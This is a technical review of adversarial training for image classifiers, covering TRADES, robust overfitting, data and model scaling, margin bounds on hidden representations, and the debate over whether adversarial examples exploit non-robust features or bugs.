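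KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the perturbed one. The first term is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23, so with β = 3 the total is 0.78. The second term penalises any change in the prediction, including a change away from a wrong answer, because it doesn't contain the label y.

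The TRADES loss has separate terms for accuracy and stability, so the designer can choose how much clean accuracy to give up for stability. RobustBench lists the same wide network trained with Mądry and colleagues' loss and with TRADES. The first version has 87.1% clean and 44.0% robust accuracy, while the TRADES version has 84.9% and 53.1%, at a very slightly smaller ε.

Increasing β can reduce both clean accuracy and robustness, although it is meant to trade the first for the second. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues varied β from 2 to 6 on a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. Clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.1%, while AutoAttack accuracy peaked at 71.3% with β = 3 and then fell to 70.7%. Talluri also describes work by Li and colleagues showing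 that TRADES can mask gradients at some settings of β, batch size and learning rate.

### Robust overfitting and early stopping

Part of the apparent advantage of TRADES probably came from when training stopped. In *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2020), Rice, Wong and Kolter tracked robust accuracy on test images throughout PGD training. Robust accuracy rose until shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then declined even though the loss on perturbed training images kept falling, a pattern called robust overfitting. In standard training, running for longer seldom lowers test accuracy much.

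The remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the weights from the best point in training. One common procedure is to set aside 1,024 training images, attack them with 40-step PGD after every pass through the data, and save the weights that score highest. Rice and colleagues found that with early stopping, plain PGD training matched nearly all the later improvements to the method, including TRADES. Their network has 53.4% robust accuracy on RobustBench, about the same as the TRADES network, but is twice as wide.

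### One-step training and its collapse

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) brought back one-step training in *Fast Is Better than Free*. They started FGSM from a random point in the allowed set, which avoided the immediate failure seen in 2017 and added almost no computation. Their small network reached 43.2% on RobustBench, close to the 44.0% that Mądry and colleagues reached with a much larger network.

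The method can work for many epochs (passes through the training data) and then abruptly fail. Like the FGSM-trained network of 2017, the network then resists the one-step attack but not PGD. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) reports an experiment in which it happened in the ninth epoch at ε = 16/255.

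Lin traces the onset to "abnormal" adversarial examples, perturbations from the training attack that fail to mislead the network. Learning from them distorts the decision boundary, which makes the next round of attacks produce more of them. Lin calls the end state a "pseudo-robust shortcut", meaning that the network has learned to defeat the one-step attack without becoming robust.

Newer work has made one-step training more dependable. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) starts from a fast method that collapses in half its runs and adds a guard that monitors training for a warning sign. None of the four guarded runs collapsed, and a ResNet-18 averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, 0.46 points above the strongest earlier fast method. In the comparison, only a multi-step method that used several times as much compute did better. Four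 runs is a small sample, but if the guard had no effect, all four would avoid collapse only about 6% of the time.

### More images and larger networks

The largest gains since 2017 have come from more training data. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and a network large enough to fit the worst perturbation of each one can memorise them without becoming robust on new images. Diffusion models, which generate images resembling those they were trained on, can supply many more. RobustBench has results for the WideResNet-70-16 architecture trained with different amounts of generated data.

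| Generated images added | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| 1 million | 88.5% | 64.2% |
| 100 million | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 50 million, from a better diffusion model | 93.3% | 70.7% |

The training recipes also differ in other ways, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of data. Wu and colleagues came closer by changing only the mixture of original and generated images. Their transformer scored 77.2% on clean images and 56.9% under 40-step PGD when trained on original images alone, and 94.4% and 73.6% when trained on generated images alone. The best mixture, nine parts generated to one part original, raised accuracy under PGD by only another 0.2 points. Clean and robust accuracy rose together, which suggests that some of the apparent trade-off between them comes from a shortage of data.

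Larger networks also tend to be more robust. Among RobustBench networks trained with the same 100 million generated images, robust accuracy rises from 58.5% for a small ResNet to 63.4% and 66.1% for two successively larger ones. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) measured how robustness grows with network size, data and the quality of the generated images. They used the results to plan a network trained on 300 million generated images, which reached 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. In their fitted curves, robust accuracy levels off near 90%, partly because some perturbations within the budget change what the picture shows.

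Wu and colleagues then trained a large transformer for 10,000 epochs and reached 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% AutoAttack accuracy. The same architecture had reached 72.17% AutoAttack accuracy after 2,000 epochs, so the longer training added 2.8 points.

### The best figures as of late 2026

The 74.97% from 2025 appears to be the highest AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues' 73.71% still led RobustBench in April 2026, but the leaderboard has no models newer than 2024. Even Wu and colleagues' network loses about 21 points of accuracy under the attack, so an attacker can change the network's correct label on roughly one test image in five. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and the same number of images, the same approach gives 82.45% clean and 44.07% robust accuracy.

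ImageNet results normally use half the budget, ε = 4/255. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) list accuracies for four robust networks on a sample of 1,000 images. The strongest, a transformer called Swin-L, has 79.7% clean and 62.3% AutoAttack accuracy, and the weakest, a ResNet-101, has 71.0% and 42.2%. With 1,000 images, the sampling error on each figure is about three points either way. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) extended the method to far larger models and datasets, and its largest transformer reached a higher robust accuracy than Swin-L, about 71%.

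### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robustness usually report a network's clean accuracy without a standard network's accuracy for comparison. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) provides this comparison for 186 robust models from RobustBench. It subtracts the clean accuracy of a standard reference model from that of each robust model, so a negative result means the robust model has lower clean accuracy. One reference is the best standard model on public leaderboards. Another is a standard network with the same architecture, or a closely related one if there was no published figure for the exact match.

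| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Mean gap to best standard model | Mean gap to matched architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | −12.0 points | −7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | −7.7 points | −3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | −29.5 points | −17.5 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | −17.9 points | −8.5 points |

The matched comparison better measures how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, since the other comparison also reflects differences between architectures. It is still rough because about half the matches are approximate, and limiting CIFAR-100 to exact matches shrinks its gap to 14.0 points. However, many of the strongest robust CIFAR models trained on millions of generated images, and the published standard networks did not, so a comparison with equal data might show a larger gap.

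The loss in clean accuracy has shrunk as methods improved. Robust CIFAR-10 models from 2019 averaged 87.0% clean accuracy, and those from 2023 averaged 93.2%. The ten most robust models still average 5.9 points below the best standard model, and the corresponding gap on CIFAR-100 is 21.2 points. The robust model is more accurate in only two of the matched comparisons, both times by less than half a point.

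### Outside the training threat model

All these scores use the same norm and budget as the training. A larger budget can only lower them, because every perturbation allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 16/255. How fast accuracy falls depends on the network. The training objective doesn't reward stability beyond ε, and the 2017 digit network's accuracy dropped sharply just past its training budget.

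Changing the norm exposes further weaknesses. Talluri tested leading CIFAR-10 models against several kinds of perturbation and found that their accuracy under the most damaging kind was 23.5 points below their average robust accuracy. The same review describes a larger test by Dai and colleagues, who attacked 16 models with nine attacks at 20 strengths each. In the worst case, the models did worse than random guessing. The test is demanding, since a single successful combination of attack and strength counts against a model, but the result rules out any claim that these networks are robust in general.

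Croce and colleagues report that adversarial training improves average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with noise, blur, weather effects and other corruptions that no attacker has optimised. Fog is an exception. On 1,000 images with the heaviest fog, a standard network scored 74.4%, and three robust networks scored 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. The robust network with the highest fog score had the lowest AutoAttack accuracy of the three, so more robustness to small perturbations did not bring more robustness to fog among these networks.

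Fog lowers contrast over large areas of a picture and changes many pixel values by much more than 8/255. This puts it well outside the allowed set, even though a person can usually still name the object.

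## What the objective requires of the hidden layers

Robust accuracy describes only a network's output. Its implications for the hidden layers are easiest to work out for the last one, because only a linear head maps its representation to the class scores.

### The margin bound

The head gives class j the score w_j · R(x) + b_j, where w_j is the class's weight vector and b_j is a constant. If the network predicts class y, its margin over another class j is

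m_j(x) = (w_y − w_j) · R(x) + b_y − b_j

Suppose a perturbation δ moves the representation by v = R(x + δ) − R(x). The new margin is

m_j(x + δ) = m_j(x) + (w_y − w_j) · v

The label y holds as long as its margin over every other class j stays above zero. A change in the hidden representation affects that margin only through its component along w_y − w_j, the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. A positive component increases the margin and makes the label safer.

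A limit on the total movement is therefore enough to protect the label. Let r be the furthest that any allowed perturbation can move the representation, and let W be the length of w_y − w_j. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the dot product of two vectors is never larger in size than the product of their lengths, so

m_j(x + δ) ≥ m_j(x) − rW

If the margin exceeds rW, no allowed perturbation can make class j overtake class y. With a margin of 3, W = 2 and r = 1, the margin falls by at most 2, so it stays at 1 or above. With the same margin and W, the guarantee holds for any r below 1.5. Nern, Georgi and colleagues prove this bound in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (2022) and use it to study what happens when a robust encoder gets a new head for a new task.

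Using the bound as a guarantee requires an upper limit on r, but an attack on the representation gives only a lower limit. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews networks that have upper limits by design. A function has Lipschitz constant K if its output never moves more than K times as far as its input. If the class scores have constant K in the ℓ2 norm, no perturbation shorter than m/(√2·K) can change the label, where m is the smallest margin. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) used this relationship to train networks with larger guaranteed radii.

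When every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the limit applies to the hidden layers too, so an input perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.5 moves the representation by at most 0.5. Adversarial training does not enforce such a limit. The resulting network usually has some Lipschitz constant, but nobody knows its value, and the easy estimate, multiplying the constants of the layers, is typically far too high to be useful.

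### What a low adversarial loss leaves free

The cross-entropy loss can be written in terms of the margins alone:

L(θ, x + δ, y) = log(1 + Σ exp(−m_j(x + δ))), summed over all j ≠ y

If the worst loss at an image is at most B, the correct class has a probability of at least e^(−B) under every allowed perturbation, and each wrong class has at most 1 − e^(−B). The margin is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so

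m_j(x + δ) ≥ −log(e^B − 1) for every δ in S and every j ≠ y

If the worst-case loss is 0.05, for example, every margin is at least 2.97. This gives one inequality for each wrong class, and the objective places no other condition on the representation.

With ten classes there are nine such inequalities. The representation in ResNet-50 has 2,048 dimensions, so at least 2,039 of them are free, meaning that movement along them changes no margin and therefore does not affect the loss. If a probe reads wing colour along one of these directions, the objective does nothing to keep the reading stable.

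Free directions can matter in practice. CLIP, a network that maps images and captions into one vector space, classifies an image by the angle between its vector and the vector of each class name. The length of the image vector has no effect on the label. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) points out that adversarial training on such labels can therefore change the lengths arbitrarily. This is a problem for systems such as LLaVA, which pass the full vector, including its length, to a language model.

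The objective also averages only over images like those in the training set. Nern and colleagues attacked the representation of a robust ImageNet network directly and measured how far it moved. The average distance was 1.27 on ImageNet photographs, 15.7 on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. New linear heads on this representation correctly classified 92% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 87% of clean Fashion-MNIST images, but only 16% and 0% under attack.

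### A two-unit counterexample

The margin bound implies that a stable enough representation gives a stable label. The converse is false, and even a network with two hidden units can be a counterexample.

Let the input be two pixels with values p = 180 and q = 132 on the 0–255 scale, and let the attacker change each by up to 8. The hidden units are

h₁ = ReLU(0.1p − 10) and h₂ = ReLU(0.5q − 60)

The score for "cardinal" is h₁ and the score for "other species" is 13 − h₁, so the margin is 2h₁ − 13 and W = 2. A probe outputs "red wing" when h₂ is at least 5.

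| Input (p, q) | h₁ | h₂ | Margin | Label | Concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (180, 132), clean | 8 | 6 | 3 | cardinal | red wing |
| (180, 124) | 8 | 2 | 3 | cardinal | no red wing |
| (172, 132) | 7.2 | 6 | 1.4 | cardinal | red wing |
| (172, 124) | 7.2 | 2 | 1.4 | cardinal | no red wing |

Since p can't fall below 172, the margin never drops below 1.4, and the label is robust to every allowed perturbation. But lowering q by 8 flips the concept without changing the margin. It also moves the representation by 4, beyond the 1.5 at which the bound stops guaranteeing the label.

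Adversarial training would not correct this. The gradient of the loss with respect to q is zero, so PGD leaves q at its random starting value and does not search for the change that flips the concept. The gradient with respect to the weights of h₂ is also zero. Multiplying those weights and the unit's constant by 100 would make the representation move by 400 instead of 4 without changing the loss.

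The label ignores h₂ completely in this example, but the concept can flip while the label holds even when the label depends on h₂. Suppose the head uses the wing a little, so that the margin is 2h₁ + 0.2h₂ − 14.2. The margin is still 3 on the clean input, and its lowest value, at (172, 124), is 0.6, so the label holds while the concept still flips. Training could reduce the worst-case loss here by making h₂ steadier, or by reducing the weight on h₂ to zero, which leads back to the first version.

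Real networks also keep their labels after movements too large for the bound to cover. Nern and colleagues put a new CIFAR-10 head on an encoder that had been adversarially trained on CIFAR-100. The network labelled 42.2% of the test images correctly under attack, but only 13.4% met the margin bound. With the robust ImageNet encoder and a dataset of scene photographs, the figures were 85.3% and 56.2%. Every image that met the bound kept its label, and so did many whose representations could move further than the bound allows. A stronger attack might have changed some of those labels, so the gap may be somewhat smaller than it looks.

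### Why training may stabilise more than it must

The algebra shows what adversarial training permits, but actual training may do more. Engstrom and colleagues found that it changes representations far outside the perturbation budget, which the objective doesn't require. It might also make concepts that the label doesn't depend on more stable, but the possible reasons for this are hypotheses that need measurement.

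The label and the concepts may share early layers. If the wing prediction and the species label rely on the same edge and colour detectors, making those detectors steadier for the label would also make the wing prediction steadier. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) offers some theoretical support, analysing a network with one hidden layer on data made from a few underlying features. If adversarial pre-training leaves each hidden unit responding to a single feature, a head trained later on clean data for another task inherits the robustness. Pre-training on clean data doesn't ensure this.

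However, early layers may have little to gain. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, attacked standard CIFAR-10 networks until they misclassified every image. A simple classifier that assigned each image to the nearest class average in an early layer still got about 40% of them right, so most of the damage appeared in later layers. But the attack targeted the output, and one aimed at the early layers might disturb them more. A fair test would attack the concept reading directly, in standard and robust networks, and compare how much it moves at each layer.

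Another hypothesis is that with more classes, a concept is more likely to overlap with a direction that the loss constrains. The weight differences among C classes span at most C − 1 dimensions, which is 9 for CIFAR-10, 199 for the 200 bird species and 999 for ImageNet, so more classes leave fewer directions free. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, found a related effect without adversarial training. They proved that a two-layer network trained to sort k clusters of data into two classes learns the average of the cluster centres, while one trained to name each cluster learns the centres separately and withstands perturbations larger by a factor of about √k. But they also constructed a network that fits the finer labels almost perfectly and is still fragile, so the benefit depends on which solution gradient descent finds.

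Su and colleagues also found more structure in the representations than the objective requires. They adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks until the networks classified every perturbed training image correctly. The average representations of the ten classes ended up at equal angles to one another and aligned with the head's weight vectors. The averages for clean and perturbed images coincided. This clustering was much weaker on test images. Networks trained with TRADES fitted their training data equally well without such clustering, so robustness doesn't depend on it. Tight clusters could also remove information about concepts. If every image of a cardinal had the same representation, no probe could tell whether the bird's red wing was visible, however stable the representation was.

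Limited capacity might have a similar effect. Mądry and colleagues found that robust classification requires extra capacity, so a network without spare capacity may drop features that the label doesn't need, including fragile ones. Probes could then decode fewer concepts, but those concepts would look more stable. If this is right, widening a robust network should bring fragile concepts back. Testing this would require measuring both how accurately probes decode each concept and how often an attack changes the probe's prediction.

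### Losses that require more

The objective can be changed so that it does constrain the interior. The most direct way is to add a penalty on how far the representation moves. With φ(θ) again standing for the worst label loss at an image, and λ for the weight of the penalty, training would minimise

E[φ(θ) + λ · max over δ in S of ‖R(x + δ) − R(x)‖²]

The margin bound then applies to concepts as well. If a linear probe has weight vector u, its reading can't flip while its score is more than r‖u‖ from the threshold. In the two-unit network, the score is 1 from the threshold and ‖u‖ = 1, so keeping the movement r below 1 would prevent the wing reading from flipping.

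If the penalty were the only loss, the network could minimise it by giving every image the same representation, which would be useless. The label loss prevents this, but the two losses can conflict. Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, tested such a penalty on CIFAR-10, using perturbations that attack the label. The angle between clean and perturbed representations was about 3 degrees, compared with about 20 degrees under ordinary adversarial training. But the classes were less clearly separated, and the penalty's gradient opposed the label loss's gradient for over 40% of the parameters. Pulling only the perturbed representation towards the clean one, and normalising clean and perturbed images separately, raised AutoAttack accuracy from 46.5% to 49.3% and clean accuracy from 82.9% to 85.5%.

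Schlarmann and colleagues avoided the useless solution by comparing the perturbed representation with that of a frozen copy of the original CLIP, which also removes the need for labels. Under attack at ε = 2/255, LLaVA averaged 33.2 points on four captioning and question-answering tasks with their encoder, 28.3 with an encoder trained adversarially on ImageNet labels, and 2.3 with the original CLIP encoder. *LORE* (2025) extends this approach by treating the balance between robustness and clean performance as a constrained optimisation problem.

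A concept-level loss constrains only chosen properties. If s_k is the network's score for concept k, a_k is the annotation and ℓ is a classification loss, the objective becomes

E[φ(θ) + λ · max over δ in S of Σ ℓ(s_k(R(x + δ)), a_k)], summed over all concepts k

The attacker now looks for the perturbation that most damages the concept readings, so in the two-unit network it would find the change to q. Sinha and colleagues trained concept bottleneck models with a loss of this type, though they used the ordinary label loss instead of φ(θ). The method needs concept annotations for the training images and does not directly protect unannotated properties.

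Adversarial contrastive training uses no labels or annotations. It makes two randomly altered copies of each image, t(x) and t′(x), for instance by cropping and recolouring. A small extra network turns each representation into a vector z, and sim is the cosine similarity between two such vectors. Training minimises

E[max over δ in S of −log(P / (P + N))]

where P = exp(sim(z(t(x) + δ), z(t′(x)))/τ), N is the sum of the same expression with copies of other images in place of t′(x), and τ here is a constant that sets how sharply the loss distinguishes similarities. The attacker tries to make one copy look unlike its partner and like some other image. Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, trained networks this way and reported robust accuracy comparable to that of TRADES.

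Telling thousands of individual images apart probably constrains many more directions than telling ten classes apart. But the loss applies to z, so R(x) can still move in any direction that the extra network ignores. The random alterations also determine which properties the network keeps. Kim and colleagues distorted the colours of their images and turned some grey, which rewards a network for ignoring colour, so a red wing might become unreadable instead of robust.

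## Which input features a robust model stops using

Adversarial training leaves much of a deep network's internal computation undetermined, but for a linear classifier we can work out exactly which inputs it keeps. The worst ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε reduces the classifier's margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so each unit of absolute weight reduces the margin by ε, regardless of the coordinate. The amount that unit adds to the margin depends on how well its coordinate predicts the label.

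### One strong coordinate and a hundred weak ones

Suppose an input has one strong coordinate, which averages 1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class. It also has 100 weak coordinates, which each average 0.05 in the positive class and −0.05 in the negative class. A classifier gives the strong coordinate a weight of 1 and each weak one a weight of 0.1, and the attacker has a perturbation budget of ε = 0.1.

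| | Total weight | Adds to the clean margin | Loses under attack | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong coordinate | 1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | +0.9 |
| 100 weak coordinates | 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Together | 11 | 1.5 | 1.1 | +0.4 |

Removing the weak coordinates would reduce the average clean margin from 1.5 to 1.0, so standard training favors keeping them. But it would raise the average margin under attack from 0.4 to 0.9, so adversarial training favors removing them.

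Under attack, a coordinate with average μ and positive weight w contributes w(μ − ε) to the average margin. When μ is below ε, this contribution is negative, and shrinking the weight reduces it but only a weight of zero removes it. Training minimizes the logistic loss rather than maximizing the average margin, but if the coordinates are independent within each class, the best weight is still exactly zero for every coordinate whose average is no larger than ε.

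The weak coordinates are useful on clean data. If each has independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, a classifier that uses one of them is right about 60% of the time, and a classifier that averages all 100 is right 99.4% of the time. The attack shifts each coordinate's mean from 0.05 to −0.05, which reduces the averaging classifier's accuracy to 0.6%.

### When accuracy and robustness conflict

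Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that for some data no training method can avoid this choice. In their data model, the first coordinate x₁ equals the label y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d coordinates is normally distributed with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is on the order of 1/√d. If p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, x₁ alone gives the right label 95% of the time, while the sign of the average of the other d coordinates gives it more than 99% of the time.

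An attacker with ε = 2η, here 0.06, can shift every weak coordinate so that its distribution matches the other class. Under this attack, the theorem limits the robust accuracy of any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ to δp/(1 − p). For p = 0.95 the limit is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. A classifier that uses only x₁ has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

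Suppose x₁ matches the label of an example, and an attacker shifts the weak coordinates. The result looks just like a clean example of the other class on which x₁ is wrong. A classifier with very high clean accuracy must get nearly all of those clean examples right, so it must rely on the weak coordinates over x₁, and it will mislabel the attacked example. More training data can't help, because the two cases look identical.

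A second theorem shows that a linear support vector machine, a classifier trained to separate the classes by a wide margin, reaches over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy when it minimises the ordinary loss. When it minimises the adversarial loss, it scores p on both. Tsipras and colleagues saw the same pattern with linear classifiers on MNIST. The standard classifier gave weight even to inputs weakly correlated with the label, while the robust one gave no weight to inputs below a certain correlation. Standard training on only the well-correlated inputs also produced a robust classifier, and adding weaker inputs raised its clean accuracy but lowered its robustness.

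The theorem applies to data in which robust features alone can't fully predict the label, and it is unclear how well photographs fit that description. People recognise the objects in CIFAR-10 images without using faint pixel patterns, and adding generated training images has raised clean and robust accuracy together. The conflict between robustness and accuracy also depends on the amount of data. In the experiments of Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training reduced clean accuracy with the full training sets but improved it with few training examples, most clearly on MNIST.

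### Definitions for arbitrary features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, extended the idea from single coordinates to any function of an image. A feature in their framework is a function f that turns an image into a number, such as how furry the image looks, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For two classes, they define three terms:

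- f is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ.
- f is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if E[min over δ in S of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ.
- f is useful but non-robust if it is ρ-useful for some ρ above zero but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0.

Under attack, the strong coordinate in the linear example still averages 0.9 in the direction of the label, so it is robust. The weak coordinates average −0.05, so they are useful but non-robust. Scaling the coordinates to variance 1 changes these averages but not their signs.

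Ilyas and colleagues argued that photographs contain many non-robust features. Standard training rewards a network for using any useful feature, so the network learns these too, and an adversarial example works by changing them. This would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data would learn similar features.

### Filtering a training set through a robust network

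If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, standard training on images without them should produce a robust network. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50 they had adversarially trained at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and altered it until the robust network's last hidden layer gave nearly the same activations for both. They gave the altered image the first image's label. Any feature the robust network ignores should come from the unrelated image, so it should carry no information about the label. They built a control set the same way, using a standard network instead of the robust one. They then trained new networks on each set without any attack and tested them on the ordinary test images.

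| Training | Clean | Attack, ε = 0.25 | Attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, images filtered through the standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Standard, images filtered through the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |

The last row shows that changing only the data can produce considerable robustness. PGD attacks of up to 2,500 steps lowered the accuracy by no more than two points. The new network is still much less robust than the one used to filter its data, partly because the filtered images differ from ordinary ones. At ε = 0.25, a network trained on filtered images scored 62.5% on test images filtered the same way and 48.3% on the originals.

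### Learning the right classes from wrong labels

The other experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough to classify clean images. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image until a standard network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then gave it that class as its label. To a person, the images look unchanged, so the labels look wrong. In one version, they chose the wrong class at random. In the other, they always used the next class on the list, so every dog was labelled "frog". They trained new networks only on these images and tested them on clean images with the correct labels. The second dataset in the table, Restricted ImageNet, groups ImageNet's animal photographs into nine classes such as dog, bird and fish.

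| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The next-class result is more informative. The visible content of those images trains the network to label dogs as frogs, and only the perturbation links the label "frog" to real frogs. Yet the CIFAR-10 network gave 43.7% of clean test images their correct label and only 16.2% the shifted label.

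When the researchers computed the perturbations on an adversarially trained network, the result reversed. The new network gave the correct label 5.8% of the time and the shifted label 65.5% of the time. Perturbations of the same size no longer contained useful information about the target class. This is fairly direct evidence that the robust network had stopped using the faint patterns that the standard network used.

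The effect also appears in medical images. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) repeats the mislabelling experiment on five medical image collections from MedMNIST. The altered training images would look unchanged but mislabelled, even to a radiologist.

### Features and bugs

In August 2019, the online journal Distill published several comments on these experiments. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) answered them in *Discussion and Author Responses*.

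In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) questioned the random-class version. Random labels start out unrelated to the visible content, but the attack can add a faint trace of a robust feature. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attack can move it by 0.1. Pushing each image towards its new label gives the feature a small correlation with that label, and a network that learns the correlation will do well on real cats and dogs. Goh trained a linear classifier that could use only ten robust features. Its accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set was 23.5% after training on the random-class images and 6.8% after training on the next-class images, compared with 10% expected by chance. Leakage therefore explains part of the 63.3% accuracy from the random-class images but apparently none of the 43.7% from the next-class images. Engstrom and colleagues replied that this concern was one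 of the reasons they had built the next-class version.

Another comment, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* by Eric Wallace, interpreted the result as distillation, in which the new network copies the old network through the labels the old network assigned. The reply was that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the new network can't be copying weights. If it copies features instead, those features must be useful on clean images, as originally claimed.

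*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some adversarial examples contain no such features. Nakkiran's attack searches for a perturbation that fools one ResNet-18 while ten others, trained from different random starting weights, still give the correct label. At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it fooled its target 98.6% of the time, about as often as PGD. But only 0.8% of its examples also fooled a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% for PGD. When Nakkiran repeated the next-class experiment with these examples, the new network learned from what the pictures visibly showed, labelling only 2.5% of clean test images correctly and giving 75.9% of them the shifted label.

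Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile features. Its images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel on a scale from −1 to 1. A ResNet-18 was trained until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones, and a change of 0.01 then altered its predictions on almost every test image. The same network had been robust after one pass through the data, so the vulnerability came from fitting the wrong labels.

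Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results and said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They argued that because some do, fixing bugs won't eliminate adversarial examples. Nakkiran's examples did not transfer, and they took this as support for the link between transfer and shared features.

Nakkiran's criticism of the definition is harder to answer. For any robust feature, one can construct a non-robust feature that takes the same values on all natural images and differs only on perturbed ones. Every dataset therefore has non-robust features in the formal sense, so we learn nothing about the data from the fact that they exist. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) describes a related case, in which adding a useless fragile function to a useful robust one produces a feature that counts as useful and non-robust. The response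 was that the experiment shows more than the definition does, because if the attack had changed only the useless part, the next-class network would have learned to label dogs as frogs.

Adversarial training repairs a flaw in one set of weights when adversarial examples exploit a bug, but when they exploit a useful feature, it removes that feature and so changes what information the network takes from the image.

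### A 2026 test of both explanations

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how much of each kind of perturbation an attack produces. For each network they attacked, they trained four more with the same method but different random starting weights, and compared the average output of these four on the original and perturbed images. If this average hardly changes, the perturbation exploits a bug of the attacked network. If it changes as much as it does between real images of the two classes, the perturbation has altered features that all the networks use.

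On a standard CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, weak attacks often found bugs, and stronger ones mostly changed shared features. On an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the attack found few bugs at small perturbation sizes and needed about 32/255, four times the usual budget, to change shared features substantially. Adversarial training therefore seems to reduce bugs and also make shared features harder to change. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, the corresponding size for changing shared features was 16/255.

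A separate test, which applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to successful adversarial examples, supports the distinction. About 95% of the ordinary PGD examples kept the attacker's label, while about 86% of the examples designed not to transfer reverted to the correct label.

The same study weakens the evidence from the filtered-dataset experiment. At ε = 8/255, standard training on a dataset filtered through a robust network gave 2.0% robust accuracy, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. The filter removes some fragile information, but Crawford and colleagues found that the filtered images still contained non-robust features.

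### Whether non-robust features help with other tasks

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that a real feature should be useful for more than predicting labels. They trained networks on images filtered through a standard or a robust network, using supervised learning and three methods that need no labels: contrastive learning, which matches altered copies of the same image; masked-image modelling, which fills in hidden patches; and diffusion training, which removes added noise. They then trained a linear head on each network's representation and divided its accuracy on ordinary test images by the accuracy that the same method reached with the original training images.

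On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, images filtered through a standard network gave a ratio of 0.645 under supervised learning, 0.141 under diffusion training and 0.074 under contrastive learning. Images filtered through a robust network gave 0.880, 0.861 and 0.775. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.307 for the standard network's images and 0.791 for the robust network's. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts that work only for the kind of training that produced them. Non-robust features extracted from a contrastive network likewise worked poorly for supervised learning, which reached 18.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 60.0% for contrastive learning.

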